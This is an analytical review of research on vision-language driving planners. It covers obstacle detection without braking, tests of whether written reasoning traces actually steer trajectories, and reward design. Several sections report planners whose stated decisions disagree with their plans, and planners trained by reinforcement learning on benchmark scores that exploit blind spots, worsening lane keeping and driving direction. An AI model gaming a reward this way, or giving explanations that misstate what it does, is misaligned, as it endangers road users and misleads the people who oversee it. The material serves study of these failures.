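To check whether the planner had detected the obstacle, the researchers trained a linear decoder, which computes a hazard score as a weighted sum of the planner's image features, using learned weights. Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.998, which means that it scores a random scene with an obstacle higher than a random scene without one 99.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Yet in every matched scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres ahead, the planner produced plans that entered the obstacle's footprint.

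The closest scenes are weak evidence that the planner ignored the obstacle, because most of its plans at 8 metres braked almost to a stop. That distance is measured to the obstacle's centre, and after subtracting half the length of a parked car and the front of the planner's car, only about two metres may remain. Some of these plans could not have avoided contact.

Closed-loop tests in AlpaSim gave the planner more room and repeated chances to react. In the first test, Cercola and colleagues placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead in 24 reconstructed street scenes. The planner had a front collision in 6 of the scenes without the added vehicle and in 19 with it. When the planner should have been braking, the vehicle was still 8 to 24 metres away, and gentle braking of at most 1.4 m/s² would have been enough.

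An inserted vehicle might look unnatural, so the second test used a car already in the recording. In one version the car kept driving along its recorded path, and in the other it stopped at a point on that path. In 24 of the 38 scenes, the planner had to brake to avoid the stopped car. It slowed by about two metres a second compared with the version in which the car kept moving, but still hit the stopped car in 13 of the 24 scenes, whereas it never hit the moving car.

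### How much past motion affected the plan

The researchers then removed or replaced one input at a time in 120 recorded clips and measured how far the average plan moved. Removing the ego history shifted the plan about ten times as far along the direction of travel as blanking the cameras did. In another 120 clips, which showed unusual events such as roadworks and dense pedestrian traffic, the ratio was about twelve. The cameras had much more relative influence on sideways movement. Replacing the reasoning trace shifted the plan least along the direction of travel.

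The paired obstacle scenes are better evidence than the tenfold difference that the planner relied too much on past motion, because the obstacle should have changed the plan and often did not change it enough. Other factors may have contributed to the tenfold difference. Without the history, the planner no longer knows the car's speed, and an error of one metre a second moves the end of a 6.4-second plan by more than six metres. Many clips may also have contained nothing to brake for, in which case blanking the cameras should hardly change the planned speed.

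A comparison across 273 moments from real recordings has a similar weakness. In each, the car was moving at 4 metres a second or more and a stationary object lay 8 to 45 metres ahead in its corridor. The planned travel distance had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the car's speed and 0.01 with the distance to the object. But most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, and none required braking, so a good driver's speed would also have been unrelated to their distance.

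### Guiding the trajectory as it forms

The second question, whether the generator could produce a stop, required an intervention. Alpamayo's generative head refines its trajectory over several steps, and Cercola and colleagues added a correction at each one without changing any of the network's weights:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt × v(xₖ) − ηₖ × ∇E(xₖ)

Here xₖ is the unfinished trajectory at step k, v(xₖ) is the change the generative head would normally make, and Δt is the step size. E is a penalty for an unsafe trajectory. Its gradient, ∇E, points in the direction that raises the penalty fastest, so subtracting it moves the trajectory towards safety. The factor ηₖ sets the strength of the correction, which is greatest halfway through the process.

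The correction works as follows:

1. The software calculates where the car would have to stop. It takes the distance to the obstacle's centre and subtracts half the obstacle's length, the distance from the car's reference point to its front bumper, and a safety buffer.
2. At each step, it calculates how far the unfinished trajectory would carry the car.
3. If the trajectory goes past the stopping point, the penalty rises with the overshoot, and the correction pulls the later positions back.
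4. The generative head makes its next change to the corrected trajectory, and the process repeats until the trajectory is complete.

For example, if the obstacle's centre is 20 metres ahead, its half-length is 2 metres, the front of the car takes up 4 metres and the buffer is 1 metre, the car has 13 metres in which to stop. Smaller parts of the penalty discourage acceleration, reversing and jerk, but only the part based on stopping distance requires braking. The extra calculation takes 3.8 milliseconds per plan.

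The guidance therefore needs as input whether there is an obstacle to stop for, how far away it is and how long it is. In the main experiment, the simulator supplied all of this exactly.

| Plans that entered the obstacle's footprint | First six sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 58.1% | 65.0% |
| Guidance with exact obstacle data | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| Guidance with estimates from the planner's image features | 16.3% | 11.7% |

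At the first six sites, all the remaining failures with exact data were at 8 metres, where a car or truck left no room to stop. Up to a quarter of the original 58.1 percent may therefore have been unavoidable. In the closed-loop test with the stopped lead car, guidance reduced collisions from 13 in 24 scenes to none.

The images, past motion, reasoning trace, starting noise and network weights were the same with and without guidance, so the generator could produce a trajectory that stopped in time, and an inability to do so cannot explain the original failures. Guidance alone is weaker evidence of what Alpamayo had learned, because a strong enough correction could force a stop from a generator that had never learned to brake. However, the planner also braked without guidance in some scenes, but too little or too late.

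The tests of guidance did not show that the planner could brake well. In the closed-loop test, the smallest gap between the two cars had a median of 18 metres, far more than a driver would normally leave behind a stopped car. In the real recordings, guidance made the planned distance depend on the distance to the object, as intended, but most of the objects were parked vehicles that the car should have passed. Cercola and colleagues describe the guidance as deliberately conservative.

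Choosing the best of the six original plans would not always have been enough. In 21.5 percent of real scenes, all six entered the footprint, and guidance cleared 91 percent of these scenes. This supports the paper's claim that guidance creates safer plans that the planner had not already produced. But the paper also gives a failure rate of 2.5 percent for plans in its real recordings. The two figures cannot describe the same scenes under the same settings, because if all six plans fail in 21.5 percent of scenes, the overall failure rate must be at least 21.5 percent.

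### Finding the obstacle without the simulator's help

A real car has no simulator to supply the obstacle's exact position. The last row of the table therefore shows how well guidance worked when small add-on networks estimated the obstacle's presence and distance from Alpamayo's image features, with its half-length fixed at two metres. The estimates worked best when the networks could use each feature's position in the image. In that case, 11.7 percent of plans at the new sites entered the obstacle's footprint, compared with 28.6 percent when the features were averaged over the whole image.

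Guidance with the better estimates did not shorten plans in the matching empty scenes, but the new sites had only 12 such scenes.

The estimators stopped working when Cercola and colleagues moved them from CARLA to AlpaSim's reconstructed streets. Retraining on AlpaSim images improved detection and distance estimates. But the estimators still had trouble telling a stopped car from one driving ahead, and a planner that braked for both would be unusable in traffic.

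### How far the explanation reaches

The difficulty with moving cars also weakens the answer to the first question. The decoder was near-perfect at telling an obstacle from an empty road, which shows that the image features contained information about an object in the lane. It doesn't show that the features indicated the object was stationary and worth braking for. Winter and colleagues found that general vision-language models represented the speed of other vehicles only weakly. Alpamayo 1.5 did better in their tests, but its features may still have lacked information the model needed when a lead car stopped.

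A decoder can show that a network's features contain the necessary information, but not that the planner uses it, because many details in the features have no effect on the output. Cercola and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the decoder only as evidence that the information is available. Their argument that this information is weakly linked to the plan also relies on the paired scenes, in which the obstacle changed the plan too little.

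Every hazard in the study was simulated. The 2.5 percent failure rate in real recordings does not show how often Alpamayo would hit something on the road, because those recordings seldom required braking. Human drivers rarely approach a stationary obstacle in their lane at speed. Luo and colleagues tested ReCogDrive on a full-size vehicle with a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstruction. It passed safely in one of five runs before they gave it extra training and in four of five afterwards. This suggests that planners also fail to brake outside simulators, but the test did not measure whether the planner had detected the pedestrian before the extra training.

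Cercola and colleagues ran the full set of experiments only on Alpamayo 1.5. They gave a shorter test to Senna, which outputs driving decisions in words. Senna chose to slow down or stop in 12 percent of cases both with and without an obstacle, although it often described the stopped vehicle. VaVAM, which plans from video without an explicit speed input, entered the footprint less often than Alpamayo in recorded scenes. In closed loop, however, it collided just as often as Alpamayo and left the road in most runs, so removing the speed input is not enough to make a planner safe.

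ReCogDrive learned to brake in ReactBench-AD without any change to its vision component, which also suggests that detection and braking are only weakly connected. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) tested two versions of another planner in closed loop in 150 AlpaSim scenes. In 64 percent of one version's front collisions and 68 percent of the other's, the final plan before impact contained no braking. The researchers suspect that the planner relied on the car's past motion, but their evidence is mixed. Blacking out the cameras clearly worsened its plans, and randomly hiding the motion history during training, a common remedy for the copycat problem, brought no clear gain.

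They then connected a separate object detector to a hand-written rule that slowed the car when the detector found an obstacle on its planned path. The average number of scenes with an at-fault collision fell from 34 to 11. The researchers had tuned the rule on the same 150 scenes, so it might work less well on others. The rule also made the car brake more abruptly, and in the first set of runs, the number of scenes in which another vehicle hit it from behind rose from 15 to 25.

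## Whether the written reasoning steers the car

A vision-language planner may write "red light, so stop" and still plan to keep driving. It generates its trajectory from the camera images and the car's recent motion as well as the text, and training may teach it to give the text little weight. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) shows a CARLA run in which the planner MindDrive wrote that it would maintain a slow or moderate speed but planned to accelerate. The car hit a pedestrian 0.4 seconds after the last frame shown.

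A planner's written reasoning may misdescribe the scene, for example by reporting a red light as green. It may also be correct but not influence the trajectory. A match between the text and the trajectory does not prove that the text influenced the trajectory, because both could follow from the same images. To find out whether it did, researchers have to change the text and keep everything else the same.

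### Edits to the stated decision

In October 2026, Manalu and colleagues reported such a test of AutoVLA, Alpamayo R1, Alpamayo 1.5 and ORION, a planner that answers several rounds of questions about the scene before it plans. They let each planner write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the planner generate a new trajectory from the edited version, with the same images, motion history and random seed.

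Some edits changed the written decision. A template could replace a decision to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the path was clear, or a language model could change "nudge left" to "nudge right". Other edits deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless characters. Because any new wording can move a trajectory a little, the researchers also paraphrased each text and subtracted the shift that the paraphrase caused. For comparison, they blanked the cameras and measured how far the same planner's trajectory moved.

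| Edit | AutoVLA (nuScenes) | AutoVLA (NVIDIA data) | ORION (nuScenes) | Alpamayo R1 (NVIDIA data) | Alpamayo 1.5 (NVIDIA data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the decision with a template | 1% | 1% | 4% | 3% | 18% |
| Have a language model change the decision | 8% | 10% | −1% | 15% | 19% |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 1% | 4% | 1% | 2% | 14% |
| Delete the text | 19% | 26% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
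| Replace the text with filler | 17% | 17% | 8% | 1% | 3% |

*Average shift of the trajectory beyond that caused by a paraphrase, as a share of the shift caused by blanking the cameras. Calculated from the published distances.*

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of normal text generally mattered more than its meaning. For Alpamayo 1.5, the meaning mattered more. Deleting its one-sentence explanation barely changed the plan, but when a language model changed the decision in that explanation, the end of the plan moved 2.1 metres further on average than with a paraphrase. Blanking the cameras moved the end of the plan 9.3 metres.

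Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is weakly coupled to the driving. That is a fair description of AutoVLA and ORION, but Alpamayo 1.5 is harder to judge. Blanking the cameras hides the road, whereas many edits to the reasoning call for only a small change in the plan, such as passing an obstacle on the other side. The averages combine these edits with ones that reverse a decision to stop. They also measure how far the plan moved, not whether it moved as the new text required.

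*VLADriveBench*, a study from Uber, tested whether plans change in the direction the text implies by inserting false text while planners drove in the CARLA simulator. On an empty road, text about a car ahead shortened the distance that Alpamayo 1.5 planned to cover in two seconds by 0.39 metres on average. Text calling for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the text mentioned the imaginary car at every step, the changes added up, and after 5.9 seconds the planner was 20.1 metres behind its normal run.

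On a second route, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote about obstacles that did not exist and got stuck in all four trials. With the acceleration text inserted, it finished the route every time. The meaning of the text can therefore steer this planner. The effect is probably smaller on real roads, because Alpamayo did not train on CARLA's artificial images and may have relied less on its cameras there. In Cercola and colleagues' tests on real recordings, replacing the trace had little effect on planned speed.

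ORION also reacted to inserted text, but not to its meaning. Inserting a text that had accompanied braking in another run shortened the planned distance by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres. A string consisting only of the word "depicts", which appeared in all of ORION's texts on that route, shortened it by 0.85 metres.

### Stated and planned directions

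Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited texts with the trajectories that came with them. They selected scenes in which the text included a decision to go left or right and checked which side the trajectory ended on.

| Planner | Scenes in which the directions matched | Typical distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (nuScenes) | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA (NVIDIA data) | 66 of 74 (89%) | not given |
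| Alpamayo R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

Alpamayo 1.5 responded most consistently to changes in its stated decision, yet its stated direction matched its trajectory no more often than a coin toss would. AutoVLA's stated direction usually matched its trajectory, but most changes to its stated decision had little effect. This may be because AutoVLA receives a driving instruction, such as "turn left", that can determine both the text and the trajectory.

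The Alpamayo figures may be low partly because of how they were measured. Some of the model's sentences describe a small sideways movement around an obstacle. If the road bends right, a car that moves slightly left within its lane can still end up to the right of where it started. The result shows that "left" in an Alpamayo trace does not reliably predict where the car will end up, but it does not show that the planner steered around obstacles on the wrong side half the time.

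### Whether the text matches the scene

To test whether the text depended on the images, Manalu and colleagues erased the object that each planner had named as the reason for its action. They removed the object, its shadows and its reflections from every camera view and earlier frame, then had the planner generate a new explanation. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 by Alpamayo R1 and 104 by AutoVLA.

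None of the new explanations still treated the erased object as present, but the trajectory did not always follow the new decision. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right around a stopped truck. After the truck was erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but the trajectory stayed about the same. The researchers do not report how often such mismatches occurred.

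Erasing the objects named in the reasoning cannot reveal hazards that the reasoning omits. *VLADriveBench* measured such omissions in staged CARLA scenes. At 10 to 20 metres from a red light, the texts from both Alpamayo versions mentioned the light only about half the time. Within 10 metres, the rate was 75 percent for R1 and 89 percent for version 1.5. ORION's texts always mentioned the light at 10 to 20 metres but were less accurate about its colour than the Alpamayo texts. In scenes with pedestrians, 60 to 72 percent of ORION's texts mentioned something that was not there, compared with 3 to 21 percent for the Alpamayo models.

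### The masking test in CausalDriveBench

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found no influence of the written reasoning on Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory in *CausalDriveBench*. They also tested another driving planner, OpenREAD, and two general vision-language models, Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason2. All four models received the same scene, in which the car was accelerating straight through a green light.

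The researchers hid the camera images, the motion history, the reasoning text or combinations of these. When they left the text visible, they replaced it in turn with explanations that called for caution near a pedestrian, emergency braking for a red light, acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. If the text steered the car, the five trajectories should have differed clearly.

When the camera images were visible, each driving planner's five trajectories were nearly identical. OpenREAD's began to differ when the researchers hid the images, and differed more when they also hid the motion history, while Alpamayo 1.5's stayed nearly identical in both cases. Hiding all the text but keeping the images and motion history also left Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory essentially unchanged. The two general models produced unusable trajectories without the images.

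Chembu and colleagues limit this finding to these four models and this one scene. It conflicts with the other two studies, in which editing Alpamayo 1.5's text changed its trajectory in many more situations. Surprisingly, an instruction to brake had no effect even when the text was the only informative input left. Perhaps the inserted text did not reach the trajectory generator in a form it could use. The single-scene result is therefore weak evidence that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning generally has no effect on its trajectory.

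A larger part of *CausalDriveBench* asks the planner what the car should do if the scene were different, for example if a light had turned red, and compares its answer with 1,000 reference trajectories. ORION left its trajectory essentially unchanged in 98.7 percent of cases, SimLingo in 80.4 percent and Alpamayo 1.5 in 34.0 percent. WiseAD did best, but made a suitable change in only 48.7 percent. However, the camera images still showed the original scene, so a planner that followed them over a contradictory prompt would fail this test, even though doing so is often safer on the road.

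### Reasoning as a by-product

Before these editing experiments, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) proposed the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis, which holds that current training makes reasoning a by-product of planning instead of a step that leads to the plan.

One study trained models on different combinations of images, written reasoning, and text giving the car's motion and route, using about 50,000 nuPlan samples in which each could be removed separately. Removing the motion and route text lowered planning scores sharply, while removing the reasoning made little difference. A model trained without images or reasoning matched or beat one trained on all three. Reinforcement learning with GRPO did not substantially change the pattern. The past-motion shortcut could explain these results, because a planner that relies on it has little need for written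 reasoning.

However, these experiments compared separately trained models. A model trained without written reasoning may learn another way to plan, so its good score does not show that the text has no effect on the plans of a model trained with reasoning. Manalu and colleagues raise this objection and avoid it by editing the text while keeping the trained model and the scene the same. Their results support the hypothesis for AutoVLA and ORION but only partly for Alpamayo 1.5.

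Training a network to write out its reasoning could improve its planning even if the text doesn't affect the trajectory during driving. To write "red light" correctly, a network has to extract the light's colour from the image. If the trajectory generator uses the same image features, it may plan better.

The evidence for such a benefit is mixed. Song and colleagues found little advantage from training with reasoning. *XCoT-VLA* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026), from the carmaker XPeng, reports that a planner with ordinary written reasoning had an average error along the road of 1.44 metres over six seconds, compared with 1.65 metres for one trained only on trajectories. In lane changes, its sideways error was 0.36 metres, compared with 0.59 for the trajectory-only planner. But the planner with reasoning had its text available while planning, so the comparison does not show whether the benefit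 came from training with reasoning or from having the text.

### Why imitation lets a planner ignore its decision

Zhang and colleagues give a short mathematical argument for how the decision and the trajectory can come apart. Suppose a planner P receives a scene x and a decision c. Imitation learning minimises the average of

ℓ(P(x, c(x)), a(x))

where a(x) is the expert's trajectory, c(x) is the decision that this trajectory carries out, and ℓ measures the difference between the planned and expert trajectories. Each recorded scene has only one trajectory and therefore only one decision.

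A second planner, P′(x, c) = P(x, c(x)), ignores the decision it receives and works out the expert's decision from the scene. On the training data, it produces exactly the same trajectories as P and has the same loss, so imitation training doesn't favor the planner that follows its stated decision. If "stop" always accompanies scenes in which the expert stopped, training never tests what the planner would do in those scenes with a different decision in the text.

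This argument holds only when the planner can work out the decision from the scene. When it cannot, the recorded decision adds information, so the planner may learn to use the text. Imitation therefore allows a planner to ignore its text but does not guarantee that it will.

### Consistency rewards and short action tokens

As one remedy, the reinforcement-learning stage in *Alpamayo-R1* includes a consistency reward, which is higher when the trajectory matches the reasoning trace. Chembu and colleagues explain that this reward is included because rewarding only the quality of the reasoning had made the trajectories less accurate.

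Independent tests suggest that Alpamayo 1.5 follows its written reasoning more closely than the earlier R1. Reversing the written decision had 3 percent as much effect as blanking the cameras in R1, and 18 percent as much in version 1.5. *VLADriveBench* found that inserted text had three to five times as much effect on version 1.5 as on R1. It attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, but version 1.5 also has a stronger base model and more training data. The stated left or right direction did not match the planned one more often in version 1.5 than in R1.

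A consistency reward can also reinforce the wrong change. If the text calls for a stop and the plan continues, the planner can earn the reward by braking or by no longer writing "stop". Only braking makes the car safer, so the reward must also measure safe driving.

Chembu and colleagues suspect that the consistency reward makes the model worse at reasoning about cause and effect. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9 percent of their cause-and-effect questions correctly, compared with 70.6 percent for Cosmos-Reason2, a general model. However, they did not retrain either model with a different reward, and they counted unreadable answers as wrong. Alpamayo 1.5 may instead have scored low because a planner trained to write one sentence about its next action is bad at answering test questions.

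*XCoT-VLA* replaces the written explanation with two to six tokens that stand for actions, such as "hold at a red light" or "slow down". The training software derives the tokens from what the recorded driver did and the likely reason for it in the scene. At run time, the planner predicts the tokens first, then uses them as input when it generates the trajectory.

With these tokens, the average error along the road fell from 1.65 metres for the trajectory-only planner to 1.32 metres, and the sideways error in lane changes fell from 0.59 to 0.31 metres. Both errors were lower than with ordinary written reasoning. The tokens took at most 66 milliseconds to generate, while longer explanations took about 280 to 310 milliseconds, over the planner's limit of 83 milliseconds.

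These open-loop results do not show how often the car would run a red light, or what it would do if someone replaced the "hold at a red light" token with another. *XCoT-VLA* also describes a reinforcement-learning stage for the tokens but reports no results from it.

### Turning the decision into a commitment

*Commit2Drive* addresses the gap in the imitation loss by training the planner on several decisions for the same scene. Each decision is to stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate, and includes a target value such as a stopping distance. A fixed rule can map any trajectory to a decision. For instance, a plan counts as a stop if its final speed is below 0.5 metres a second.

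For each recorded scene, software creates trajectories for the other decisions by keeping the expert's path and changing the speed along it. It discards those that would hit recorded traffic or break certain traffic rules, such as by keeping speed towards a nearby red light. The planner then has to produce a different trajectory for each remaining decision, so it can no longer reach a low loss by inferring a single trajectory from the scene alone.

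| Planner | Stated decision differs from plan | Stated decision differs from actual driving | Plan follows a decision imposed by the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindDrive | 80.1% | 80.2% | 27–30% |
| SimLingo | 59.6% | 19.4% | 32% |
| Commit2Drive | 1.8% | 52.4% | at least 99% |

*The first two columns cover the same ten Bench2Drive routes. The last covers other sets of frames.*

The last column is the strongest evidence that the decision controls the plan. When Zhang and colleagues trained the planner only on the expert's decision, without the extra trajectories, it followed every imposed decision in 32.4 percent of frames, compared with 99.0 percent for the full method.

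The MindDrive figures in the first two columns probably exaggerate its inconsistency. Zhang and colleagues treated "maintain moderate speed" as a decision to keep the current speed, but a slow car might have to accelerate to reach a moderate speed. When they compared the text and the plan only on whether to yield, the two differed in 18.8 percent of frames on the same routes.

Better agreement between text and plan improved driving only modestly. Commit2Drive succeeded on 55.9 percent of all Bench2Drive routes. MindDrive succeeded on 46.6 percent when Zhang and colleagues ran it, but its developers had reported 55.1 percent. SimLingo's published success rate was higher than either planner's even though its text often disagreed with its plan, but it trained on different data.

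Making the trajectory follow the written decision helps only if the decision is right. When MindDrive's decision and trajectory disagreed in recorded scenes, the decision was wrong in 71 percent of cases and the trajectory in 13 percent, judged against the expert. Forcing the trajectory to match the decision would often have made it worse. Commit2Drive therefore also retrains the part that makes the decision, and rules out keeping speed or accelerating when the planner detects a red light for its lane.

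The same design lets ordinary software make the decision. Zhang and colleagues added rules for red lights and imminent collisions, and the planned trajectory followed 7,372 of the 7,375 decisions these rules produced. Yet the driving score on ten routes fell slightly, from 53.1 to 51.6. The test was small and did not aim to find good rules, but it shows that a planner can follow decisions reliably without driving better.

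The car's actual motion still differed from Commit2Drive's stated decision in about half of the frames. The planner makes a new decision at every step, so it can switch from "stop" to "keep speed" before the car has stopped. The training links each decision to the plan made at the same moment, but does not make successive decisions consistent.

### What a trace can tell an investigator

Suppose a car runs a red light and its log contains the sentence "stop for the red light". That is good evidence that information about the light reached the part of the network that writes the text, so a missed light is a less likely cause. But the trajectory generator may not have used that information. The planner may have run without using the text, planned too little braking, or replaced the plan a moment later. The controller may also have failed to follow a good plan.

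A planner can detect a hazard correctly and still describe it wrongly, so a trace that reports a green light does not prove that the planner failed to detect a red one. ORION has separate outputs for detected objects and for language, and Zhang and colleagues compared the two in the frames they could score. The outputs contradicted each other about an imminent hazard in 12.9 percent of those frames, and the language output was wrong in 84 percent of those cases.

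An investigator with the model and its recorded inputs can test whether the written reasoning affects the plan by rerunning the model on the same moment. If changing "stop" to "continue" in the text leaves the plan unchanged, the written decision probably had little influence on it. If changing the light's colour in the images alters the text but not the plan, the planner detected the change without acting on it. Software can also compare the text with the plan while the car is driving, but it misses errors that appear in both, as when a planner writes "green light, continue" and drives through a red light.

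## What happens when the reward omits a rule

Imitation trains a planner to match recorded drivers, even where they broke rules. Reinforcement learning lets developers reward safe and lawful driving directly, but only where the reward measures it. Many developers use a benchmark score as the reward, so behaviour that the benchmark doesn't measure is neither rewarded nor penalised in training.

### How a benchmark score becomes a reward

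Reinforcement learning needs a program to score each trajectory the planner tries, and benchmark software already does this. *ReCogDrive* (2025), like AutoVLA, rewards each trajectory with the PDMS that NAVSIM calculates for it.

Some developers add terms to the PDMS or switch from it to another reward, but neither reward below has a term for traffic lights or stop signs. *Unleashing VLA Potentials in Autonomous Driving via Explicit Learning from Failures* (2026) adds a reward for ending near the human driver's endpoint, and gives full marks to any plan that ends less than two metres from it. If the human stopped at a stop line, a plan that ends 1.5 metres past the line still gets full marks. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) starts with the PDMS, then switches to a reward based on collisions, the drivable area and distance from the human endpoint.

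Suppose a car is behind a slow cyclist and the planner generates two plans. One stays in its lane and covers 80 percent of the reference distance. The other straddles the lane line for three seconds to get past and covers 90 percent. If both pass every PDMS check, the first scores 91.7 and the second 95.8, so training favours the plan that leaves its lane. Under the EPDMS, which includes lane keeping, the first would score 93.8 and the second 84.4.

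In this example, lane keeping conflicts with progress, which the reward does measure. Lane keeping could also get worse without such a conflict. Imitation keeps a planner near the middle of the lane because the human drivers drove there. Once the PDMS outweighs the imitation loss, training penalises the planner only slightly for drifting half a metre to one side.

Both cases illustrate Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Among planners trained only by imitation, a high PDMS may go together with good lane keeping because both come from copying careful drivers, but a planner trained on the PDMS itself can score well without good lane keeping.

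Rewards based on human judgement have gaps too. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, identified two in Waymo's Rater Feedback Score. The score checks a plan's position only at three and five seconds, so the plan can stray at other times without affecting the score. It also counts only the best match among up to three rated trajectories, so a planner can learn to aim for whichever is easiest to match. For training, the researchers checked the position every second and combined all the rated trajectories with fixed weights. They kept the official score for testing.

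They also trained several other planners on the ratings. One of them, Curious-VLA, improved from 5.83 to 7.16 on the full set of rated scenes, but it had trained on most of those. On scenes it had not trained on, it improved only from 5.81 to 5.95, because it had mostly learned what the raters liked in the training scenes.

### Driving against traffic at no cost

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, examined whether a higher score is still evidence of better driving after developers have optimised for it. They describe three blind spots:

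- **Omission:** the score gives a behaviour no weight.
- **Thresholds:** every value within a limit gets the same score.
- **Smoothing:** the simulated car does not follow the plan exactly, so some faults in the plan disappear before scoring.

The first two follow from a simple formula. Let D be a measured behaviour, c = h(D) its subscore and S the total score. A small change in D then changes the total at the rate

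dS/dD = (∂S/∂c) × h′(D)

The first factor is zero if the total leaves out the subscore. The second is zero if changing D doesn't change the subscore, which is the case anywhere inside a pass-or-fail limit.

Zhu and colleagues demonstrated omission with driving direction, which NAVSIM records but leaves out of the PDMS. They simulated a car that followed the centre of its route, then shifted its path sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres without changing the speed. From 37 scenes, they selected 42 pairs of centred and shifted cars in which both passed the collision and drivable-area checks, made almost equal progress and had the same results for comfort and time to collision. The shifted cars drove an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic, but the average PDMS differed by only 0.002 points out of 100.

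The near-tie follows from the PDMS formula, because the researchers had matched the plans on everything else it measures. The test shows that wrong-way plans can score this well in realistic scenes, but not how often they do, because the researchers excluded those that another check would have penalised. If driving direction had been a gate, as it is in the EPDMS, the wrong-way plans would have scored about 80 points lower.

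### Planners before and after reinforcement learning

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether planners get worse at unscored behaviour in practice. On NAVSIM's 12,146 standard scenes, they compared released versions of several planners from before and after reinforcement learning.

| Planner | PDMS | Lane keeping | Driving direction | Heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 86.3 → 90.5 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
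| ReCogDrive-8B | 86.9 → 90.3 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 98.0 → 97.4 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 98.7 → 98.5 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive, version 1 → 2 | 88.1 → 90.9 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 98.1 → 96.8 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

*The first three measures are out of 100. Heading jitter, in radians, measures how much a plan zigzags, so lower is better. Qwen-Drive's change in driving direction could be due to chance.*

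ReCogDrive-2B, the version with 2 billion parameters, had the largest drop in lane keeping, at 5.8 points. Because that check is pass-or-fail, the drop means it failed in about 700 more scenes. The rise in its PDMS still reflected safer driving in some respects. In the original scenes of the harder navhard set, it stayed on the drivable area 90.7 percent of the time after reinforcement learning, up from 82.7 percent before.

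The gain from reinforcement learning shrank or disappeared under broader scores. When Zhu and colleagues rescored ReCogDrive-2B's existing plans with the EPDMS, the gain fell from 4.2 points to 1.9. In the official two-stage navhard test, which also penalises successive plans that disagree, the planner scored 27.8 before reinforcement learning and 27.0 after, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

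Optimising for a score can have the same effect without any further training. TOAD searches for higher-scoring plans while the car is driving, using the PDMS predicted by the planner DrivoR. On navhard, one round of search raised the actual PDMS of the top-ranked plan by 0.8 points, but its driving-direction score fell from 94 to 91. TOAD's full procedure limits this decline by penalising plans that move too far from the original. The driving-direction score rose slightly in a version that included driving direction in the search, but that version also used a different trained model and other weights, so the added term may not be the only reason.

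NoRD also used the PDMS as its reward, but its lane keeping, driving direction and jitter improved along with the score. It also gained 7.9 points on the two-stage navhard test. A behaviour that the reward leaves out can therefore get worse, but does not always do so.

One possible reason is that NoRD started with a much lower score. Even after reinforcement learning, its PDMS was below ReCogDrive-2B's starting score, and its driving-direction score was slightly below what ReCogDrive-2B's had fallen to. A planner may be able to improve in every respect until it has corrected its basic mistakes, and only then start to improve some behaviours at the expense of others. NoRD also builds its plans from a fixed set of human movements, which may prevent some of the zigzagging. Zhu and colleagues did not test these explanations.

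NoRD's results also show how a subscore can be misleading. Its progress score rose by about nine points, although it planned slightly slower and shorter drives. NAVSIM gives a plan zero for progress if it fails either safety gate, and the share of NoRD's plans that passed both gates rose from 81.7 to 92.3 percent. Among the plans that passed, progress hardly changed.

### Differences inside the limits

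The PDMS includes comfort, but almost every plan passes the comfort check. Zhu and colleagues found 410 failures in 291,504 evaluations, or 0.14 percent. Because the comfort term has nearly the same value for every plan, it does very little to push reinforcement learning toward smoother plans.

The same problem affects planners that choose among many candidates. DiffusionDrive version 2 generated 800 plans per scene, and in 274 of 450 navhard scenes, several shared the highest PDMS. On average, about 147 plans were tied. Some of the tied plans zigzagged much more than others, but the score could not be used to choose between them.

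Plan-R1, a planner that works from object data, shows that driving can become less smooth after reinforcement learning while staying within comfort limits. In nuPlan's closed-loop simulator, with other vehicles replaying their recorded paths, its overall score rose from 85.5 to 88.9, and it left the drivable area less often and obeyed speed limits more consistently. Average peak forward jerk rose from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³, but the comfort score showed no clear change. The increase is minor, since NAVSIM's limit for the same quantity is 4.13 m/s³, and passengers would probably accept it in exchange for fewer departures from the road.

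Replacing a pass-or-fail comfort check with a continuous score does not necessarily change which planner ranks higher. When Zhu and colleagues tried three such scores on the existing plans, DiffusionDrive version 2 kept 65 to 98 percent of its lead over version 1, even though its plans zigzagged more. One reason may be that all three scores still measured the simulated car's motion, which can be much smoother than the plan.

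### Jagged plans and smooth motion

NAVSIM uses a controller to steer the simulated car towards each planned position instead of placing it there, and a motion model limits how quickly the car can respond. A jagged plan can therefore produce a fairly smooth drive, and the score is based on the resulting motion.

After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but in the simulated car's motion it rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². The planner could therefore output much harsher movements with little effect on its score.

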